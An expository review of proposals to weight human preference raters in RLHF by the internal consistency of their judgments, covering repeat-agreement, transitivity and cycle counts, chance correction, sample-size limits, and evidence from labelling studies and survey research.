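# Weighting Human Preference Raters by the Internal Consistency of Their Judgments

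## Preference labels and the case for weighting raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. These people, called raters, compare two answers to the same request and record which is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label, which can also indicate a tie or how strong the preference is. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

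Raters differ in care, knowledge and taste. Some hurry, and some answer questions on which they hold no view, giving what survey researchers call non-attitudes. One proposal for dealing with this is consistency weighting, in which developers would give a rater's labels more influence if the rater's judgments fit together and less if they often contradict each other, down to a weight of zero, which excludes the rater entirely.

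### From one comparison to a reward model

OpenAI researchers had raters compare short summaries of Reddit posts, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reproduces one of the hard pairs. The post comes from a woman planning her wedding, whose mother left when she was 14. Her future mother-in-law is coming along to look at dresses, and the woman fears she will burst into tears and offend her. She is also struggling to organise her bridal party. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It covers more of the post than Summary B, but the woman never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B mentions only the tears and the offended mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

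Raters on that project marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. Other projects offer anything from a thumbs-up button to a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Most of this detail is lost before training, because almost everyone reduces the labels to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, as Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

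P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Four votes out of seven is 57%, so if those seven labels were the only evidence, the best-fitting lead for summary A would be about 0.29.

Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, a number that falls as the recorded choices become more probable under the model. For N labels it is

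L = −(1/N) × the sum over all labels of log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

OpenAI used a loss of this form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The formula doesn't include who gave a label, so every label carries the same factor, 1/N, whether the rater read both answers twice or clicked at random. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says this explicitly, treating all comparisons as binary and "of equal weight". Because ordinary training counts labels equally, a rater's total influence grows with the number of labels they give. At one stage of the Anthropic project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

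Careless labels distort the scores in this set-up more than their number suggests. Each label shifts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. Where A leads by two points, a label for A has a weight of 0.12 and a label for B has a weight of 0.88, so one careless label for B cancels about seven careful labels for A. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the cumulative effect with a simple model in which a rater attends to a pair with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If 80% of attentive raters would choose A and η is 0.7, only 71% of the labels favour A, and A's fitted lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.90.

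Weighting replaces the common factor with one that depends on the rater, which matters most when the vote is close. Suppose two of the four people who chose summary A had contradicted themselves so often on other questions that the developers halved their weight. A's weighted total would fall from four to three, tying it with B. On a pair that split six to one, halving the weight of two raters in the majority would lower the majority's share only from 86% to 83%.

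### Agreement with oneself and agreement with others

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that labelling is a form of measurement. They borrow two terms from the social sciences to describe it, reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated) and validity (whether it is correct). A rater who always picks the longer summary is perfectly reliable, but the labels are informative about quality only where it happens to correlate with length.

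Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in separating stability (a rater's agreement with themselves) from reproducibility (agreement between raters) and accuracy (closeness to a given standard). A rater can look unstable without having been careless. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) defines test-retest reliability as sameness over time, assuming that the thing measured has not changed, but a rater may have thought again and changed their mind.

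Most projects look only at agreement between raters. Harvey and her co-authors think it is a mistake to treat this agreement as proof of validity, because raters can all misread the concept in the same way. Few papers report how often raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did. They then had 16 people label 50 items for each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and repeat the work two weeks later. The raters gave the same answer as before 74.2% of the time, while pairs of raters agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. None of the tasks involved comparing two answers. The researchers had also picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary material.

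Abercrombie and colleagues use the two measures together to interpret raters' answers. They treat an item as straightforward if raters agree with themselves and with each other. They infer a real difference of view if raters stick to their own answers but differ from one another, and an ambiguous item or poor work if raters agree neither with themselves nor with each other. The scheme is sensible, but their experiment did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the agreement rates, and the two researchers hardly agreed on the sorting. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical breakdown of labelling disagreements, gives better support for the idea that raters can dissent consistently. In its case study, disagreement came largely from stable tendencies of particular raters, and certain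 pairs of raters consistently agreed or consistently disagreed.

Internal consistency is how well a rater's judgments agree with one another, and it takes three forms here. Repeat-agreement is the share of repeated questions that a rater answers the same way both times. Transitivity means that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Logical coherence is agreement between judgments on different but related questions, such as two wordings of the same request.

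### What makes the proposal attractive

None of these checks requires knowing the right answer. This matters a lot for preference labels, because an answer key is hard to obtain. In OpenAI's summarisation project, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive rater from one who often guesses. They assumed an ideal expert who knows how the whole population would split on every pair. On three of four real preference datasets, the expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater, because most pairs in them are close calls. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can pay for so much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, but would then have to find someone to check the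 experts. Showing a rater some pairs twice avoids this problem, because the rater's second answer can be compared with the first. In their calculations, this method told careful raters from careless ones with fewer errors than the ideal expert over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where most pairs were close calls. This was true even when attentive raters sometimes changed their answers. Each repeated pair provides less information the more often attentive raters do that, and how often they do it has to be determined empirically.

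Consistency weighting also need not penalise dissent. Consensus weighting gives raters influence according to their agreement with others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, infers each rater's reliability from conflicts between raters. A rater who always puts accuracy before coverage, and who would choose summary B both today and next month, would lose influence under consensus weighting wherever most raters care more about coverage, but not under consistency weighting. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots in social situations, adopted consistency weighting for this reason. It repeated 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gave more weight to participants whose choices stayed stable, to separate personal preference from noise.

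However, a rater who consistently misunderstands the criterion also passes this test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before combining them. They give the example of two raters, one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer with perfect consistency, so repeating the questions will not reveal that they are judging different things.

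### Three meanings of label quality

Whether consistent raters give better labels depends on what a label should match.

Some comparisons have a correct answer, as when only one of two programs runs. The wedding pair partly has one, since summary A contains a false statement. In such cases, researchers can compare raters' choices with the correct answers and see whether consistent raters score higher. This is the cleanest kind of test, but it applies least to questions of tone or taste, for which developers most need human raters.

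A preference label may be meant to capture the rater's settled view, the one they would hold on another day and under another wording. No one else can overrule the rater about what that view is. Repeating and rewording the question directly tests whether the view is settled, but the evidence is partly circular because "settled" mostly means stable.

A good label may also be one that helps train a better model. Developers ultimately pay for this, but it is the hardest kind of quality to trace to an individual rater. Liu and colleagues note that developers pool labels from many raters, often with AI-generated labels, so the finished model's performance is a late and noisy sign of any one rater's effort. A label's usefulness for training can also differ from its correctness. The OpenAI summarisation team found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones, but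 including them still helped. Excluding raters who agreed poorly with others did not help either. Those results concern confidence and agreement with other people, and Ghafouri and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering or weighting by internal consistency improves a reward model. They do give a reason to prefer reducing a rater's weight to excluding the rater, since a noisy label can still carry information.

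The choice among these targets depends on what raters are there to do, which developers seldom spell out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to label, in which case the correct label is the one the designers would give. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide the matter as a representative sample of the public. Coyne considers it inappropriate to judge raters by answer keys or by their agreement with each other when they hold this authority or provide evidence of a community's preferences. Self-consistency avoids that objection because it uses no outside standard. But a sample has authority because it is representative, and any unequal weighting changes the sample.

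### How developers screen raters

Early RLHF projects mostly judged raters by their agreement with the researchers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI left quality control to the labelling company Scale AI, which sometimes checked work against the researchers' own labels and discarded data from low-quality workers. A year later, the summarisation team kept raters who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers, and fired the lowest performers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers, both on flagging sensitive text and on comparing answers. The screened raters later agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group from the same vendors that had taken no screening test. These figures give no sign that screening raised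 agreement between raters, though OpenAI had not set this up as a trial of screening, and the test was partly meant to find people alert to harmful content.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead spot-checked raters' writing, guessing that good writers would be good judges, and did not filter raters on agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lighter checking. They later found that they agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time. Coyne reads OpenAI's procedure as extension and Anthropic's as evidence. On that reading, the 63% figure would be much less worrying for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

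Documents from 2025 and 2026 show more raters per pair and more filtering of individual labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used more than 6,400 raters and required degrees or work experience for the specialist subjects. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. This is a crude form of consensus weighting, applied to individual labels. If three raters give −2 and two give +2, the dataset records a clear preference but not the disagreement.

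Smaller projects describe simpler procedures. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) used three raters per sample and resolved disagreements by review and aggregation rules. *StoryAlign* (2026), which collected judgments of short stories, reviewed a random sample of the work after every 50 groups of stories. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained 16 raters to interpret the criteria in the same way, but expressly did not try to make their tastes the same. It is hard to say how typical these practices are. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of papers from 2018 to 2025, found that studies that use people to evaluate model outputs omit details of recruitment, training and quality control more often than studies that build datasets. Lambert calls data collection the most opaque part of training a modern model.

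Few of these documents report checking whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, is one that does. The researchers first removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete answers and other odd behaviour. Ten raters then came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers concluded that "slightly better" judgments were too unstable to rely on. They tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer much better, and did not reweight any raters.

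## Measuring whether raters repeat their own judgments

The simplest check on a rater's consistency is repeat-agreement, which is how often the rater prefers the same answer when shown a pair again. Developers measure it by putting some of the pairs a rater has already judged back into the queue without telling the rater. Repeat-agreement is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because it depends on which pairs the rater saw twice, how much time passed between the two judgments, and where the answers appeared on the screen.

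### Setting up the repeats

If the second showing comes too soon, raters may simply remember what they chose. Abercrombie and colleagues looked for guidance on how long to wait in the 56 papers they had collected. More than a quarter gave too little information to work out the gap, and most of the others repeated items within a single session. The longest gap was a year. Two papers tested different gaps, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, raters agreed with themselves less as the gap grew.

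Fading memory or real changes of mind could explain that decline, and a gap long enough to rule out memory gives raters more time to change their minds. Raters also drop out during long gaps. Of the 30 who began the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 finished it. Those who come back are probably more conscientious than those who don't, so the results may overstate the whole group's consistency.

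Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used a much shorter gap. Their eight raters scored how similar two AI-written answers were, first overall and then, a day later, for meaning and form separately. In each round, every rater saw three pairs a second time, with the answers' positions swapped and at least 12 other items in between. On a five-point scale, the raters repeated their original score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and they were never more than one point off. These results are decent evidence of the group's consistency, but very weak evidence about any one rater, because each had only three repeats per measure.

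Swapping the left and right answers matters more for preferences than for similarity scores, because a rater who habitually picks the left-hand answer will look consistent if the layout stays the same. Developers should swap the answers on at least some repeats.

Every repeat takes the place of a new label, and Amidei considers the time and money spent on repeats the method's main drawback. Repeats can make up a large share of the work. In an early study of training translation systems on human judgments, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had raters compare 400 pairs of translations and then judge 100 of them again, so a fifth of the judgments were repeats.

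### What repeat-agreement measures

Suppose a rater facing a certain pair makes their usual choice with probability p, and each showing is a fresh draw. The two answers match if the rater makes the usual choice twice, which has probability p², or the unusual choice twice, which has probability (1 − p)². Repeat-agreement, a, is the sum:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

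| Chance of the usual choice (p) | Repeat-agreement (a) | Corrected for chance (2a − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Repeat-agreement makes raters look less steady than they are, because a rater who slips on just one of the two showings breaks the match. Someone who makes their usual choice four times in five scores only 0.68. Scores also differ little among the least steady raters. Someone who leans 60–40 scores 0.52, and someone flipping a coin scores 0.50.

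The inversion is exact only if p is the same for every pair. A rater who always makes the same choice on half the pairs and chooses at random on the rest has a repeat-agreement of 0.75. The formula turns this into a p of 0.85, but the rater's average p is only 0.75. The inverted figure is best treated as a summary that tends to overestimate the average p.

The last column of the table corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce. It uses Cohen's kappa, (a − c) / (1 − c), where c is the agreement rate expected by chance. With two answers chosen equally often, c is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 2a − 1. The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the others. A rater who marks 90% of texts as harmless would match themselves 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) even if they assigned the labels at random, so a raw rate of 0.82 would be no better than chance. A tie button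 lowers chance agreement, to about 0.37 if a rater calls 18% of pairs a tie and splits the rest evenly.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to rating scales and incomplete data. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) repeat the usual rules of thumb that an alpha above 0.8 is strong and one near 0.6 is still acceptable, but warn that the interpretation depends on the task. Those rules concern agreement between raters and would be strict if applied to one rater's self-consistency. Someone who makes their usual choice nine times in ten on every pair has a corrected score of only 0.64.

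### Hard pairs and small samples

Two equally careful raters can get very different scores if they judge different pairs. If a careful person makes their usual choice 90% of the time on the first rater's pairs and 60% of the time on the second's, the raters will score 0.82 and 0.52. A careless rater with easier pairs can also score higher than a careful one with harder pairs. Someone who flips a coin on three in ten of the easier pairs makes the usual choice 78% of the time and scores 0.66, compared with the careful rater's 0.52 on the harder pairs.

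The best evidence on how much difficulty matters comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the patients switching sides and their details in a new order. Each person's p, the share of the time they made their usual choice, averaged close to or above 99% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three contested pairs. The same 52 people would therefore have a repeat-agreement of about 0.98 on the easy pairs and 0.76 to 0.79 on the contested ones.

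Developers can deal with this by giving every rater the same repeated pairs, or by comparing each rater's score with how others score on the same pairs. The first method is simpler, but it requires raters to work on the same material, so it doesn't suit projects in which people judge answers to their own questions.

Chance also makes the measured rate imprecise. If a rater's true repeat-agreement is a and they repeat n pairs, the measured rate has a standard error of √(a(1 − a) / n). For a true rate of 0.80 and 20 repeats, the standard error is 0.09 and the 95% margin is about ±0.18, so the rater could easily score anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. That range corresponds to a p between about 0.74 and 0.99. *RobotEQ 3.0*, the robot benchmark that gave more weight to steadier participants, repeated 20 scenarios. With 100 repeats, the margin shrinks to ±0.08. Distinguishing a rater whose true rate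 is 0.82 from one whose true rate is 0.68 takes roughly 150 repeats from each, given the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference and 5% risk of a false alarm.

The margin would matter less if raters differed widely, but data from Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that screened raters may not. Their 16 raters each repeated 200 labels on the same items, so difficulty was equal. Repeat-agreement rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Chance alone would give 16 equally consistent raters a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the real differences between raters also have a standard deviation of about 3 points (variances add, and 4.3² is roughly 3² + 3²). With only 20 repeats per rater, chance would have contributed almost 10 points, and real differences would have made up less than a tenth of the variance in the scores. Weights based on such scores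 would be mostly noise. These raters all had perfect approval records on the recruitment platform, and scores would vary more in an unscreened crowd that includes people clicking at random. Repeat agreement is much more useful for finding those people than for ranking the other raters.

### Rates in preference and rating data

The most direct measurement for chatbot answers comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and matched their original judgments 68.0% of the time. If there were only two options, that would mean a p of about 0.8. But participants could also call a pair "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than reversals. The 95% margin of error is at least 11 points either way, and probably more, because 75 judgments by ten people are not independent.

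The rate is fairly low given the set-up. Participants were judging answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so they presumably cared about the topics, and the researchers had picked the pairs whose answers differed most in substance. But two very different answers can be equally good, which may explain the low rate.

When participants had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". The 15-point difference is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is about 22 points, so chance alone could explain it. It therefore only weakly supports the researchers' decision to set the "slightly better" pairs aside. The 73.9% may matter more, because it means that participants did not repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences three days later.

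Machine translation has the longest record of such measurements and accounts for more than half of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found. From 2008 until 2017, the field's main annual competition ranked systems by having people compare their outputs, then switched to scores from 0 to 100, according to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) pointed out that judges who saw the same two translations twice agreed with themselves only at low levels. Researchers still check self-agreement in newer methods, such as the one in *Error Span Annotation*, where evaluators mark the mistakes before they give a score. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), which has an AI system help with the marking, brought evaluators back after two months to repeat their judgments.

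Kreutzer and colleagues provide the closest parallel to preference labels. Their 14 raters, university students fluent in German and English, compared pairs of translations and could choose neither. Their average self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51. If ties were rare, this means raters gave the same answer to a repeated pair about 75% of the time. Another 16 students scored single translations on a five-point scale and averaged 0.40. The difference was not statistically significant, and raters within each group varied widely, so the study doesn't establish that comparing is easier to do consistently than scoring. The researchers had also chosen pairs of similar length whose quality differed as much as possible by an automatic measure, which may have raised self-agreement on the comparisons.

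Other rating tasks give similar results. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, had people estimate how likely it was that a blurry or puzzling video frame came from an event such as a wedding. Five months later, five of them scored 60 frames again. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, compared with 0.67 between different people. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people twice judged how much the sections of 50 research papers contributed, and their relative rankings were more consistent than their exact scores. That is mildly encouraging for preference labels, which record only an order.

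### Why raters change their answers

A mismatch alone doesn't show why a rater's two judgments differ. Weighting raters by how often they repeat their own judgments makes sense if most mismatches come from carelessness, but much less sense if most come from pairs that are hard to judge or from raters changing their minds.

Repeated questions detect careless raters best on pairs that are easy for the individual. Where an attentive rater makes the same choice 99% of the time, their repeat-agreement is 0.98, while that of a rater who guesses on three pairs in ten is 0.74. Where an attentive rater is torn 60–40, the two rates are 0.52 and 0.51, and no affordable number of repeats would tell them apart. Liu and colleagues' calculations favoured repeated questions where most pairs were close calls, but they meant pairs that divide the population, and each person can be quite sure of their own answer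 on such pairs. In one of the contested kidney cases, participants' choices split 53 to 47, but the average participant made their usual choice 86% of the time.

Haste, an obvious sign of carelessness, played little part in the kidney study. On all three contested pairs, participants took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. Misclicks don't explain the changes either, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back on fewer than 2% of them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight they gave to factors such as age-related life gain and time on the waiting list. The closer two patients scored under a person's own weights, the more often that person's answers changed, with a correlation of 0.54 for the contested pairs. This is partly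 circular, because the repeated pairs were among the choices used to estimate the weights. The researchers had also excluded sessions with a failed attention check, so few careless answers remained to be found.

Reading behaviour can help show whether a rater is rushing or hesitating. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of chatbot answers so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse. Long reading times and frequent movement between sections were associated with lower agreement between raters, which is consistent with the choice being close. Skimming is harder to interpret, because a rater who uncovers few of the words may be careless or may have seen at once that one answer was very poor.

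A rater may also hold no view at all. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he reported that on typical policy questions only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from coin flips. On one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. They should have matched less well if opinions were gradually shifting. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions and everyone else answered as if at random. The other questions fitted this account less exactly.

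Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions could produce the same pattern among people with real opinions. In this kind of model, the correlation between answers in two years is the reliability of the question multiplied by the correlation between people's true opinions in those years. If opinions drift gradually, three rounds are enough to separate the two:

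reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 and the correlation between true opinions in different rounds is 1. Converse took such correlations as evidence that people had no opinions, but by this calculation they are evidence of perfectly stable opinions that were measured badly.

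The formula can't settle the matter, because it also counts random answers from people with no opinion as measurement error. Achen also argued that if people without opinions were the source of the error, the least informed should have been much less steady, but the error hardly varied with education or interest in politics. Later, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject and found that the averages were far more stable than single answers. Averaging cancels out independent errors, so ten questions with a reliability of 0.4 each give an average with a reliability of 0.87. However, an average can be steady because someone leans left or right in general, even if they have no view on any of the ten policies. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, found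 stable policy views mainly among people who know where the parties stand. Noisy questions explain much of the drift, but probably not all of it.

For preference labels, the dispute is over whether instability comes from the rater or the pair, which researchers can check by repeating the same pairs with many raters. In data from Abercrombie and colleagues, the material seemed to matter more. After a rough correction for chance, repeat-agreement varied by about 12 points between items and only about 3 points between raters. Their raters were classifying contested texts, so the balance could be different for chatbot answers. Raters comparing two answers also have both texts in front of them, so they can form a view on the spot more easily than someone answering a question about housing policy. But they may lack a settled idea of what "better" means. Disability advocates had this trouble when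 they compared AI-generated pictures in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). They could not say consistently whether it was worse to show a disabled person as childlike or to leave out the disability, and the researchers switched to scoring one picture at a time.

The same study shows how learning can look like inconsistency. One advocate scored a set of pictures again after six months, and the two rounds agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large differences more than small ones) of 0.54. In several cases the advocate had lowered a score after noticing a mistake, such as a blindfold on a blind person or a cane that made no sense in the scene. The researchers attribute the changes to the advocate getting better at spotting mistakes, rather than to random noise. They may be right, but they rely on a handful of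 examples, and the overall distribution of scores was much the same in both rounds. Scores should have been clearly lower in the second round if the advocate had become stricter across the board.

Showing repeated items a third time would help distinguish learning from random wavering. If a rater wavers at random between answers A and B, the sequence A, B, A is as likely as A, A, B. After real learning, A, B, A should be rare. The timing of the repeats also matters. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters labelled the same texts before and after the main task, so changes in their labels include the effects of whatever they learned in between. Developers who set weights using repeats spaced this way would risk penalising the raters who had improved most.

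Some biases persist however often a rater repeats a judgment. *From Citations to Contributions* found that an AI model reproduced its own judgments more closely than people did, but warns that the model may only have been repeating the same bias. A rater who secretly passes the questions to a chatbot would probably score very well on repeat consistency.

The habit of favouring one side of the screen is easier to catch. A rater with no view on any pair might pick the left-hand answer 80% of the time. If the answers stay in place when the pairs are repeated, this rater scores 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²), the same as a rater who picks the answer they prefer 80% of the time. If the answers swap sides, the score falls to 0.32 (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Swapping the answers in half of the repeats gives an overall score of 0.50, the same as a coin flipper's, and the gap between the two halves shows that position is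 the cause.

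## Measuring whether raters' preferences are transitive

Researchers can check transitivity without repeating questions, because the check compares a rater's judgments on different pairs of answers. If a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the answers fits all of them. Amidei, who proposed transitivity as a measure of rater consistency, adds that the check needs only one round of work, so its results are less affected by raters relaxing their standards as they tire.

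### Counting cycles

Three answers make three pairs, so a rater who has to pick a winner from each pair can respond in eight ways. Six of these fit a ranking and two are cycles, one in each direction. With more than three answers, the natural measure of intransitivity is the number of groups of three that form a cycle.

The number of wins for each answer is enough to work this out. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two, and an answer with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. The remaining triples must be cycles, so for n answers

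cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum over all answers of w(w − 1)/2

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistence:

coefficient = 1 − (cycles / largest possible number of cycles)

The largest possible number of cycles is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A rater with no cycles scores 1, and a rater with the maximum number scores 0.

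Suppose a rater compares five answers in all ten pairs and follows the order A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, except that they prefer E to A. A and B have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each. Summing w(w − 1)/2 over these win counts gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 transitive triples. The other three of the ten triples are cycles (A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E). Five answers allow at most (125 − 5)/24 = 5 cycles, so the consistency coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

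That is a low score for a single departure from a ranking. If the rater had reversed B and C instead, there would be no cycles, because the choices would fit the ranking A, C, B, D, E. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme case with 102 options, where reversing one pair creates either one cycle or 100, depending on the pair. Confusing the best answer with the worst is arguably more serious than confusing two adjacent answers, but it may also be a misclick.

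### Cycles from guessing and noise

For a rater who flips a coin, the eight patterns are equally likely, so one triple in four is a cycle on average. With five answers to compare, the coin-flipper averages 2.5 cycles and a coefficient of 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 of the rater who slipped once. The coin-flipper also has a 12% chance of producing no cycles at all, so one set of five answers is not enough to identify them.

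Larger sets bring a different difficulty, which Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, says H. W. Morrison pointed out in an earlier paper. The largest possible share of cyclic triples is half for five options but falls towards a quarter as the number of options grows, and a rater who chooses at random also averages a quarter. With many options, the count therefore hardly distinguishes a maximally inconsistent rater from a random one. The coefficient also changes meaning with the size of the set, since a random rater averages 0.5 with five options but 0.25 with ten.

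Raters with a definite ranking produce cycles too if their choices are noisy. Suppose someone ranks three answers A, B, C, picks the better of two neighbours 75% of the time, and picks A over C 90% of the time. The chance of a cycle is then

(0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10) + (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.056 + 0.056 = 0.11

These percentages follow the Bradley-Terry model with equal gaps between the answers. Odds of 3 to 1 for each pair of neighbours multiply to 9 to 1 for the extremes. Other gaps give other rates:

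| Better neighbour chosen | Best chosen over worst | Triples that are cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

Like repeat-agreement, the cycle rate therefore depends on how close the answers are as well as how careful the rater is. If a second rater guessed on three in ten pairs of the third row's material, their cycle rate would be 18% instead of 11%. Telling these two raters apart would take about 400 triples from each, or 1,200 comparisons if the triples shared no pairs. About 380 repeats of the same pairs would be enough. However, the comparisons in the triples are all new labels that developers can train on, and comparing every pair among five answers provides ten triples from ten comparisons.

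Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions of a cycle are always equally likely, so each contributed half of the 11%. If most of a rater's cycles run in the direction that some rule would predict, random slips are a poor explanation. A very high cycle rate is also informative. In *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, Rubinstein and Segal (2011) proved that a chooser who forms a fresh impression of both options at every comparison, and picks whichever seems better at that moment, produces a cycle with a probability of at most 8/27, or about 30%.

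### Testing probabilities instead of single choices

Since noise alone produces cycles, psychologists usually ask whether a person's choice probabilities are transitive. This property, stochastic transitivity, comes in three strengths, which *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between smells, sets out clearly. Suppose a rater picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Then:

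- Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to pick A over C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires them to pick A over C at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the two.

The noisy rater with rates of 75%, 75% and 90% satisfies all three conditions despite producing a cycle in one triple out of nine. Anyone who fits the Bradley-Terry model also satisfies them. Testing the conditions takes many judgments of every pair. Tversky collected 20 per pair, or 200 from each person for five options. That is feasible in a laboratory but hardly in a labelling project, where all 200 judgments would go to one prompt.

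### Search results and the effect of ties

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, measured how often people's comparisons of web pages are transitive. They asked crowd workers which of two pages was more relevant to a query. They used 12 queries with 12 pages each, which gave 220 triples per query, and collected at least three judgments of every pair. When workers had to pick a winner, 96% of triples were transitive, compared with 75% when workers could also call the pages equivalent.

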